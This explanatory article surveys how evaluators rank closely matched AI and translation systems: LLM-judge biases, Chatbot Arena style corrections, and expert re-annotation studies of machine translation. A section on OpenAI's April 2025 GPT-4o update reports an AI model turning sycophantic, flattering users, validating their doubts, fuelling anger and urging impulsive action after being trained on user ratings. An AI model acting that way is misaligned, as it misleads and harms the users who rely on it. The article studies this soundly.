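Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, used Likert ratings and pairwise comparisons to evaluate 15 models that proposed hypotheses from incomplete evidence. In scientific fields, 95 to 98% of an LLM judge's ratings were 4 or higher out of 5, and the models' averages in each field were within one point of each other. The same judge's pairwise verdicts spread the models over 345 to 490 points on an Elo-type scale.

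Zhong and colleagues divide the second spread by the first and report that ratings compress the differences by a factor of 430 to 725. That ratio means little, since the size of an Elo point is a convention. Human experts also judged 1,500 comparisons, and these produced nearly the same order overall (rank correlation 0.98), which better supports the pairwise ranking. But comparison did not separate the two leaders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which finished 1.3 Elo points apart, a gap that implies a win rate of 50.2%.

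## What decides the vote when two answers are equally good

Annotators who see no difference in quality between two answers may still pick one because it is longer, tidier, more confidently worded or shown on the left. These preferences hardly matter when one answer is clearly better, but they can decide the vote when the two are close.

### A fixed bias and a shrinking difference

Suppose model A is better than model B, but B writes longer answers, and voters' liking for length is worth 20 Elo points to B in every comparison. The votes then reveal

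A's observed lead = A's quality lead + bias

where the bias is −20. In the table, the bias stays fixed while A's quality lead shrinks. The last column divides 20 by the sum of 20 and A's quality lead.

| A's quality lead | A's win rate without bias | A's win rate with bias | Bias as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 73.8% | 9% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 61.3% | 17% |
| 20 | 52.9% | 50.0% | 50% |
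| 10 | 51.4% | 48.6% | 67% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 47.1% | 100% |

With a lead of 100 points or more, A still wins comfortably. With a lead of 10, A finishes behind B. Random mistakes by annotators could not cause this reversal. By the formula used earlier, an evaluator who collected about 9,500 decisive votes would have an 80% chance of finding a significant result in B's favour. The resulting ranking would be reliable but not valid, because A is the better model.

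A preference for the left-hand answer harms a ranking less than a preference for length does, because the evaluator can randomise which model appears on the left. The left-hand preference then helps both models equally often. It still decides individual votes, but it cannot reverse the order of two models over many votes. Randomising position does not remove a preference for length, because B's answers are longer on either side of the screen.

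### When swapping the answers changes the verdict

Position bias is easy to measure in LLM judges because an evaluator can show a judge the same pair in both orders. If a judge in effect adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first, swapping the answers changes the verdict only when the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus. Inconsistent verdicts should therefore be most common on pairs that are close in quality.

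*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested judges on pairs of similar answers, both sampled from GPT-3.5 for the same question. Most judges favoured whichever came first. The same judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical. More recently, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested three small models as judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

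*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that, across 15 judges, consistency depended strongly on the quality gap between two models and only weakly on the length of the text. However, the study estimated the gap from the judges' own verdicts, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. If a judge is inconsistent on 40% of pairs, a model's estimated win rate can never be more than 30 points from 50%, however unequal the models are. Part of the link between small gaps and inconsistent verdicts therefore comes from the method.

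*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) avoids this problem by using independent review scores. A language model compared pairs of academic papers on 20 points, with each pair presented in both orders. Its verdicts were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart. The effect was statistically significant but weak, perhaps because the researchers deliberately chose papers that differed substantially in quality, which left few close pairs.

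The judge's ability also matters, because a judge that cannot detect a difference between two answers must treat them as equal. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Across 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more consistent on JudgeBench.

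Norman and colleagues also found judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same pairs in the same order several times, its reliability coefficient was 0.992, the highest in the study, but the share of wins it gave to one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a coefficient of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a coefficient of 1. High repeatability is unsurprising here because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic.

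### Two correct answers, one of them repeated

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) gave models questions with known answers, then asked an LLM judge to pick which of two answers it was more confident was correct. In almost 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the verdict.

Some models, especially weak ones, fail to stop after their final answer. They repeat the last sentence or write out more questions and answers in the same format. To find out whether this affects the verdict, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs of answers to a set of reasoning tasks. The answers in each pair were either both right or both wrong, and neither contained any repetition. The researchers then made two altered versions of each pair, adding the question and answer three more times to the end of answer A in one and answer B in the other. OpenAI's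 o3 judged all three versions.

Answer A won 65% of the original comparisons, 29% when A contained the repetition, and 81% when B contained it. That 52-point swing (95% interval 46 to 57) is about what a 200-point Elo penalty would produce between two otherwise equal answers. In 108 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the swing was only 7 points, and its interval included zero.

The judge may have penalised repetition just as heavily in those 108 pairs. If being right were worth 600 Elo points, a correct answer would win 99% of the time when the 200-point penalty fell on the wrong answer and 91% when it fell on the correct one, a difference of only 8 percentage points. A bias that decides votes between equally good answers can therefore be hard to detect when one answer is clearly better.

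In this study, the penalty for repetition helped the ranking because repetitive answers were also more often wrong. Remeli and Hardt still recovered much of the models' order by accuracy when they used only pairs of answers where correctness could not decide the verdict. They got 16% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 10% when they used every comparison. Pairs with only one right answer were more informative. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using only those pairs cut the share of model pairs in the wrong order from 7.4% to 3.4%.

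A cue like repetition helps distinguish models only when they differ on it. In the reasoning tasks, GPT-4o never repeated itself, while the small Qwen3-0.6B did so in 98% of its answers. But repetition cannot separate GPT-4o from another model that never repeats itself.

The study's good overall results are also weak evidence about close models. Its main analysis left out models within one percentage point of another in accuracy. When Remeli and Hardt restored them on GSM8K, the rank correlation with accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. But just 40 of the 820 pairs among the 41 models are adjacent in the accuracy ranking, so putting adjacent models in the wrong order barely affects the correlation.

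### Adding confidence without adding content

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) tested three other features: an assertive tone, dense and wordy language, and flattery. Four LLM judges each chose between two MT-Bench answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to add one of the features, with instructions not to change any facts, and the judges compared the pair again.

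The rewriting reversed about 35% of the judges' preferences when they compared answers in pairs, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The results were similar for all three features and for both small and large judges. Some reversals may have other causes, since a rewrite can improve an answer in unintended ways.

In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program could verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed them. When both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, judges who scored them separately gave both the same score in 85 to 93% of pairs, but judges who compared them directly called a tie only 2 to 7% of the time.

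The researchers then varied the gap in quality. One answer followed all three instructions, while the other broke one, two or three of them. Judges generally identified the better answer by both pairwise comparison and separate scoring when the tone was unchanged. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, separate scoring remained accurate but pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer had broken only one or two instructions.

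This is good evidence that comparing answers can magnify an irrelevant difference, but it doesn't show that scoring them separately is better whenever two answers are close in quality. A judge can clearly see that an answer breaks a formatting instruction without seeing another answer. Two answers that both follow the instructions may still differ in subtler ways, and a judge that gives both a 7 will miss those differences along with the irrelevant ones.

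Tone can mislead people too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reported that annotators noticed fewer factual errors when an answer sounded confident. In a close comparison, an assertive tone can therefore make an answer more appealing and also hide the error that should have decided the verdict.

Length may influence newer LLM judges less than it did older ones. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But they used only one set of instructions and averaged over all pairs on MT-Bench. That average could easily hide a preference for length that mattered only between equally good answers. The penalty for repetition, similarly, almost disappeared when one answer was correct.

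### Length and formatting in human votes

Chatbot Arena's organisers have tried to separate style from the rest of a model's score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group, which then ran the site, added four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores. The z's are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ's are the weights that voters appear to give them. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so a gap of 20 words counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. The software estimates the scores and weights together. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, it attributes part of a wordy model's success to length and lowers that model's score.

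Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If z is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win 56% of votes against an equally strong model. That equals a lead of 43 Elo points, more than the 26 that separated first place from tenth in November 2026.

Before the correction, five models shared sixth place:

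| Model | Length corrected | Formatting corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th | 4th | 4th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th | 4th | 6th |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 8th | 9th | 9th |
| GPT-4o mini | 8th | 11th | 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 15th | 15th | 18th |

The votes had put these models level, but the correction spread them over 15 places. It left the leader, ChatGPT-4o, in first place.

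The corrected ranking may still differ from the true order of quality. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and that longer answers may also have more substance. A model that writes out its reasoning may give answers that are both longer and more often right, in which case the correction removes some of the credit for accuracy. Showing voters the same answer with and without headings would be a better test of formatting, but the evaluator would still have to decide whether headings count as quality, since they help readers find one step in a long set of instructions.

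A correction that suits one kind of prompt may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it investigated.

In April 2025, Arena extended the analysis to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this figure is not adjusted for differences between the models that wrote the answers, and users sometimes ask for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". When Arena corrected for tone and emojis along with formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

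Developers can also train a model to suit the voters. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the publicly released version to the site and changed its policies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a flawed update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, passed the company's tests partly because users liked it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

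Before the release, three kinds of evidence were available:

- **Offline tests**, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that examined behaviour.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, were less comfortable. Some were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

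None of the experts explicitly reported sycophancy in this round of testing, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague warning, and it released the update.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each seemingly beneficial alone, combined to cause the sycophancy. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

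User ratings therefore influenced both the training and the trial. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings makes a model more agreeable, and the change looks like an improvement in a trial that relies on similar ratings. A larger trial would have measured users' preference more precisely but would not have shown what caused it.

The case fits the pattern of a bias deciding a close comparison, but OpenAI's account does not prove it. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle, which suggests that the two versions were similar in other respects. But it gave no figures for the trial, so it is unclear how strongly users preferred the new version, or how much of that preference came from flattery rather than real improvements.

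In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may reasonably prefer an encouraging answer to a blunt one on a single occasion yet be worse off after months of encouragement, and a pairwise comparison records only the immediate preference.

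OpenAI said it would add tests to its release process that measure sycophancy directly, instead of leaving it hidden in an overall preference. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good.

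## Translation re-annotated by experts: differences the standard campaign missed

OpenAI planned to test for one fault, sycophancy, whereas translation researchers ask annotators to mark every error. In an English–Russian study, careful error marking separated systems that a standard evaluation had left tied. But the study also used different annotators, so the method alone may not explain the result. Even professionals often disagree about which words are wrong.

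### Two ways to score one sentence

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, came out of European research projects between 2012 and 2018. The annotator highlights each error, assigns it a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and grades its severity. A formula then turns the marks into a penalty. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that have become standard:

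| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Segment too garbled for the annotator to list its errors | 25 |

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. The weight therefore does not measure how much a major error harms a reader.

Error Span Annotation, or ESA, requires less detail. The annotator marks each error as major or minor, without categorising it, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. That score is the annotator's judgement, not a sum of penalties. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, expected people to score a segment more accurately after marking its errors.

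One of their examples is the sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a system translated into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". *Eingeben* means to enter data, so the translation means that the writer typed the dimension in.

Under MQM, an annotator might mark the verb as a major mistranslation (5 points) and the lower-case "ich" as a minor spelling error (1 point), for a penalty of 6. But choosing the wrong verb also made the auxiliary wrong, since *habe* should be *bin*. An annotator who marks both the verb and the auxiliary as major errors would give a penalty of 11. The ESA annotator in the example marked both and gave the translation 70 out of 100.

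When errors overlap, the MQM penalty depends on whether the annotator counts one mistake or two, while an ESA annotator can allow for the overlap. MQM penalties also grow with the length of the text. Repeating a text with two major errors raises its penalty from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse.

### When professionals reordered the systems

The Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT, runs an annual competition in which people judge translation systems. In 2020, its raters scored segments from 0 to 100 without marking errors. Freitag and colleagues then had professional translators apply MQM to ten translations, some of them by humans, of 1,418 English segments into German and 2,000 Chinese segments into English. Three translators marked each segment. Some translations moved a long way:

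| Translation | Languages | WMT rank | MQM rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase | English–German | 10 | 3 |
| eTranslation | English–German | 9 | 6 |
| Online-B | English–German | 5 | 9 |
| Human translation B | Chinese–English | 9 | 2 |
| DiDi | Chinese–English | 2 | 9 |
| VolcTrans | Chinese–English | 1 | 3 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese–English, their ranking was negatively correlated with the WMT ranking. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the paraphrased translation came last at WMT because less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

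The expert re-annotation differed from WMT's campaign in more than its use of error marking. WMT's Chinese–English raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human one without seeing the Chinese source. Its English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators.

Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of six professionals rate the same segments from 0 to 6, without marking errors. Their ranking was almost identical to the MQM ranking, except that it swapped one adjacent pair in English–German and had one tie in Chinese–English. When crowd workers used the same 0–6 scale for English–German, their average scores for the ten translations spanned 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. In this study, the choice of raters mattered far more than whether they marked errors.

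Freitag and colleagues still argue that evaluators need MQM when two systems are close. They point to DiDi and Tencent, whose average ratings differed by only 0.04 points. Their MQM penalties, 5.48 and 5.19, look much further apart, but MQM penalties also vary more than the ratings do. The gap is 29% of the distance between the best and worst machine translations on the ratings and 35% on MQM, so MQM has at most a small advantage.

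### Eight translations, judged three times

By 2024, WMT had adopted ESA. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, re-annotated part of that year's English–Russian test to see whether more careful annotation would reveal differences the campaign had missed. They chose 497 segments and eight translations of each, for 3,976 segment-system pairs. One translation was human, and the others came from Claude 3.5, GPT-4, Llama3-70B, an anonymous online service, and the companies Dubformer, Unbabel and Yandex.

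Thirteen professional linguists used a new protocol called RATE, which has ten main error categories and a severity scale from 1 to 5. They also gave separate scores out of 100 for accuracy (whether the meaning is right) and fluency (whether the text reads naturally). The overall score is the average of the two. To calculate an MQM penalty, Popov and colleagues counted severities 4 and 5 as major errors and 2 and 3 as minor ones.

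A larger in-house group judged the same translations with ESA. These annotators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they did not need a translation degree or translation experience.

| | Original campaign (ESA) | In-house group (ESA) | Linguists (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
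| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Clusters by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters by weighted errors | 4 | 5 | 8 |

A statistical cluster is a group of systems whose scores do not differ significantly, so eight clusters means that every translation differed significantly from every other. By overall score, the original annotations put seven of the eight translations in one cluster. Only Llama3-70B, which had come 13th of 14 in the official ranking, was outside it.

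The 34-second figure comes from the English–German experiment in which Kocmi and colleagues introduced ESA, not from the English–Russian campaign. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), the campaign's report, gives an average of 23 seconds for English–Russian. The linguists may therefore have spent more than sixteen times as long on each segment as the original annotators, not eleven times.

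The original scores also show a ceiling effect. Most individual scores were close to 100, and the averages of the top seven translations fell within 4.9 points of one another. The top seven spanned 8.0 points in the in-house group's scores and 9.6 in the linguists'. An annotator who notices no errors has little reason to give anything but a very high score, so missed errors push all the systems towards the top of the scale.

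The linguists' separate scores revealed differences that an overall score would hide:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Unbabel | 76.1 | 81.1 | 78.6 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |

The human translation and Dubformer's had almost the same overall score, but Dubformer's was more accurate and the human translation was more fluent. Yandex and GPT-4 were less than 2 points apart overall, yet GPT-4 scored 4 points higher on accuracy and 8 points lower on fluency. Someone might reasonably choose GPT-4 to translate a contract but Yandex to translate a novel.

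Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy but not in fluency. They compared the systems with only one human translation of each text, all from a single agency. According to the campaign report, that agency improved its work after the organisers showed it poor scores from an automatic check.

### How much of the gain came from the method

Most of the improvement appeared without a change of format. Using ESA, the original annotators' overall scores produced two clusters, while the in-house group's produced six. Switching to RATE, with different people and more time, added only one more. A more detailed format does not guarantee clearer differences. In the legal evaluation discussed later, detailed rubrics did worse than simple comparisons.

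Popov and colleagues attribute much of the difference to better-qualified annotators, but formal qualifications seem an unlikely explanation. The campaign report describes the original annotators as professional translators, while the in-house annotators did not have to be translators and still marked five times as many errors. The in-house group spent more time on each segment, and its instructions included examples of major and minor errors specific to English–Russian translation.

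A further test suggests that annotation time is not the whole explanation either. Popov and colleagues had the in-house group annotate everything twice more, with a different person each time, and averaged the three sets of scores. At the median speed, three annotations take about 7.4 minutes per segment, longer than one linguist took. The ranking moved slightly closer to the linguists' ranking, but the overall scores still formed six clusters. Three fairly quick readings may not replace one slow one, because averaging scores cannot recover a subtle error that every annotator missed.

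Two other differences make the comparison with the original campaign harder to interpret. The campaign collected 370 English–Russian assessments per system, compared with 497 in the new study. The larger sample alone would reduce the standard errors by about 14%, or somewhat more if some of the 370 fell outside the chosen segments. Popov and colleagues also showed annotators all eight translations of a segment together, which makes differences easier to notice. WMT (2026) also planned "contrastive" human evaluation for its latest campaign. The next section covers side-by-side error marking.

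Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would have the same people use every protocol, but they could not afford one. At each group's median time per translation, judging all 3,976 translations would take about 38 hours at the original pace, 163 hours for the in-house group and 418 for the linguists. In 418 hours, annotators working at the original pace could judge eleven times as many segments, which would cut the standard errors by a factor of 3.3. That might distinguish more systems, but it would not reveal errors that hurried annotators consistently miss.

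Some evidence favours the ESA format itself. When WMT moved from plain scores to ESA in 2024, the number of clusters among 114 systems rose from 37 to 59, although annotators made about half as many judgements per system. The campaign report warns that much else changed between the two years. WMT also switched to a statistical test that compares scores segment by segment, which usually detects smaller differences when systems translate the same texts.

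### Whether all eight translations really differed

The eight clusters in the RATE results should be read with some caution. Claude 3.5 had an average penalty of 9.27, and the human translation had 9.38. In an ordinary comparison of averages over 497 segments, this gap of 0.11 would be significant only if the penalties had a standard deviation below 0.9 points. But a single major error adds 5 points, and some segments had penalties of around 50.

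Popov and colleagues used a test that ranks all the individual scores instead of comparing averages. It can give a significant result when one system has more flawless segments and the other has fewer very bad ones, even if their averages are almost equal. The systems do differ in that case, but their averages are little help in deciding which is better.

The result also depends on the scoring formula. When Popov and colleagues added up the linguists' 1-to-5 severity marks instead of converting them to MQM penalties, Dubformer, the human translation and Claude 3.5 fell into a single cluster, although the marks were the same. An evaluator who picked the formula that produced the most clusters could mistake an effect of the weights for a difference in quality.

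Five of the six researchers work for Yandex, whose system was in the comparison. By overall score, it came fifth in both the original annotations and the linguists' ranking. By weighted errors, it came sixth in the original annotations, fifth with the linguists and third with the in-house group. These placings give little sign of favouritism. The organisers of the original campaign also included employees of Dubformer, Google and Microsoft, which all build translation systems. An independent replication would still be useful, ideally in another language pair.

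### Whether more marks mean better marks

The linguists marked seven times as many errors as the original annotators, but some of the extra marks may reflect personal taste. In the English–German experiment, Kocmi and colleagues found a similar difference between two groups of professionals using MQM: one marked 0.53 errors per segment and the other 3.37. The two groups still agreed on the order of 74 of the 78 pairs of translations, so the extra marks hardly changed the ranking. The number of marks could matter more for close systems, since groups are most likely to disagree about pairs with small differences.

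Annotators who work quickly do miss real errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators marked the damaged text only 56% of the time, and MQM annotators 76%. But 86% of the damaged translations received a lower ESA score than the originals. Some annotators apparently noticed the problem and lowered the score without marking it, which is one reason to collect an overall score as well as the marks.

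Popov and colleagues found that the linguists' marks covered 90% of the errors in the original annotations, while the original marks covered only 21% of those the linguists marked. This suggests that the linguists found nearly everything the first annotators had found, and much more.

The 90% figure is probably too high, however. Two marks count as a match if they share even one character, so a group that marks more text will match more often by chance. A segment also counts as a 100% match if the original annotators marked nothing in it. If 60% of segments had no original marks, a match rate of 75% on the rest would produce an average of 90%.

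The in-house group is a better comparison because it marked almost as many errors as the linguists. The linguists' marks covered 65% of the in-house errors, and the in-house marks covered 52% of the linguists' errors. Two in-house annotators overlapped by 59%, so the linguists and the in-house annotators disagreed about as much as two in-house annotators did. The two groups also marked nearly the same number of major errors, so most of the linguists' additional marks were for smaller errors, which are the hardest to verify.

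### How reliably people mark errors

Kocmi and colleagues asked their MQM annotators to judge the same translations again two months later. The two sets of marks overlapped in only 29% of cases, and the severity and detailed category both matched in 8% of cases. Some of this inconsistency comes from annotators missing errors in one of the rounds and some from annotators changing their minds, but these figures do not show how much each contributes.

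Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) examined this more directly in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Professional translators received a translation with errors already marked, and could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. They did not know whether the first set of marks was their own, another translator's or a program's. The ranges below cover Chinese–English and English–German news.

| Response to the earlier marks | Own marks | Another translator's marks |
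|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| New marks, relative to the original number | 30–41% | 55–59% |

Translators who reviewed their own annotations added three or four times as many error marks as they deleted. The person and the format were the same both times, so this is good evidence that annotators miss errors on a first reading that they would recognise on a second.

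The second reading also made separate translators agree more. Riley and colleagues scored the overlap between two sets of marks from 0 to 1, giving half credit where the severity differed. After a second reading of both sets, the overlap rose from about 0.31 to 0.37 for Chinese–English and from 0.34 to 0.39 for English–German. Agreement on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another rose from 53% to 57% for Chinese–English and from 57% to 65% for English–German. These gains are modest, and translators still disagreed on more than a third of such comparisons.

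People who review existing marks may accept errors that are not there. To test for this, Riley and colleagues added false major errors to text that none of the first three translators had marked. On average, translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one translator left 79%. An evaluator who uses this method could add a few false marks to identify annotators who accept marks too readily.

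Starting from a program's marks helped translators, even though the programs had found far fewer errors than people do. For each mark they received, translators added about 1.7 new ones in Chinese–English and 2 in English–German. Their final judgements agreed better with the twice-read human annotations than judgements made from scratch did, and took 2 to 12% less time.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared agreement across many more languages. It measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 for no matching errors to 1 for a complete match, and counted two marked errors as matching if they shared any text. Pairs of human annotators scored 0.51 on MQM data from WMT 2023, 0.45 on ESA data from WMT 2025 and 0.36 on a set of long web texts in 70 language pairs.

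For nearly all languages and types of text, agreement on overall scores was also below a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The main exception was Egyptian Arabic, where alpha exceeded 0.90 because about 60% of the translations had the same obvious fault. They were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and the human annotators consistently gave them zero. Language models acting as annotators gave them high scores, despite instructions to give them zero.

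Even when annotators disagree about individual errors, a large enough sample can produce a reliable ranking. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a single annotator would have to mark 951 segments per system for English–German, and 3,720 for Chinese–English, to produce a ranking that correlates at 0.9 with one based on all their data. With ten translations, a correlation of 0.9 on their measure still leaves about two of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, and those are likely to be the pairs closest in quality.

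Almaghout and colleagues argue that minor errors increasingly decide the order of leading systems, which would make low agreement on those errors a serious problem. On the WMT 2023 data, agreement between human annotators was 0.33 for minor errors and 0.45 for major ones. Agreement between humans and the four language models tested was only 0.12 to 0.17 for minor errors. On the long web texts, however, people agreed slightly more about minor errors than major ones.

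Major errors also still occur. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators in WMT's 2026 campaign, which still used ESA, marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded 49.1% of them as major. With MQM's weights of 5 and 1, the major errors would make up 83% of the total penalty. Two systems with similar numbers of major errors could differ mainly in their minor ones, but a few disagreements over severity could easily outweigh that difference, since changing one error from minor to major adds as much to the penalty as four more minor errors.

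## Marking errors side by side, and on harder texts

An annotator who marks errors in one translation at a time may penalise a phrase in system A's output and overlook the same phrase in system B's. If the phrase is a major error, A scores 5 points worse under MQM, even though the two systems did equally well on that sentence. Researchers have tried to reduce this kind of noise by showing annotators several translations at once, and to make real differences larger by choosing harder texts.

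### The same translators, three methods

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same outputs in three ways. In ordinary MQM, they marked errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they saw two translations together and marked errors in both. In side-by-side ranking, they only said whether one translation was better, much better or about the same as the other, without marking errors.

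The outputs came from WMT's 2023 competition, with five pairs of systems for Chinese–English and five for English–German. Song and colleagues chose pairs whose scores on an automatic metric did not differ significantly, including the top two systems in each language pair. The same three translators judged each text under all three methods. The table reports agreement on whether A was better than, worse than or equal to B, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

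| | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on the top two, Chinese–English | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Agreement on the top two, English–German | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Segments tied, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Segments tied, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
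| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Time per translation, compared with MQM | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Side-by-side MQM produced the highest agreement in every row and helped most with the top two systems, but even its best figure is far below the usual minimum of 0.667. Agreement also depended on segment length. For Chinese–English, it was 0.32 on the shortest third and 0.17 on the longest third. Chatbot answers often run to several hundred words, so the gain from comparing them side by side may be smaller.

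Marking two translations side by side made annotators more consistent about errors that both shared. When they worked on one translation at a time, they marked the same words in both 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they saw the translations side by side, those figures rose to 68% and 79%.

Consistency also rose, to 47% and 64%, for pairs of systems that never appeared on the same screen, so seeing the translations together does not explain all of that improvement. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' standards in general. Consistency may also have risen because the translators did the ordinary MQM work in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had more practice and were reading the translations for at least the second time.

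In Chinese–English, the translators marked fewer errors side by side (9,779, down from 13,275) but more major ones (3,502, up from 2,730). Minor complaints about style fell by more than half. A check of 50 segments from one system showed that the same translators had missed many accuracy errors when they saw its output alone. If two translations give different meanings for one Chinese phrase, at least one is probably wrong, so the annotator has a reason to recheck the source. The annotator gets no such clue when both translations share an error. In English–German, the number of errors changed little.

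### What ranking alone kept and lost

Ranking without error marks agreed with the other two methods on the order of all five Chinese–English pairs of systems and four of the five English–German pairs. The exception was a pair of online services whose translations were worded similarly. One scored significantly better under both forms of MQM, while the other came out slightly but not significantly ahead in the ranking. Translators called a tie in 37% of their rankings of this pair, compared with 17% under ordinary MQM.

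Song and colleagues conclude that ranking is efficient but limited in detecting subtle differences. The reversed pair supports this, but the results as a whole do not, since ranking found significant differences in eight of the ten pairs and each form of MQM found them in only six. Ten pairs are too few to show that ranking is better. The extra differences that ranking found may also reflect qualities, such as a pleasant style, for which MQM deducts little.

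Annotators could also rank two and a half times as many translations in the time that ordinary MQM takes, which would reduce the standard error by more than a third. But ranking doesn't produce a list of errors, which developers need to fix a system and readers need to check a verdict. The methods also agreed much less about single segments than about systems. Ordinary MQM and ranking gave the same verdict on only 54 to 57% of segments.

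### Three translations on one screen

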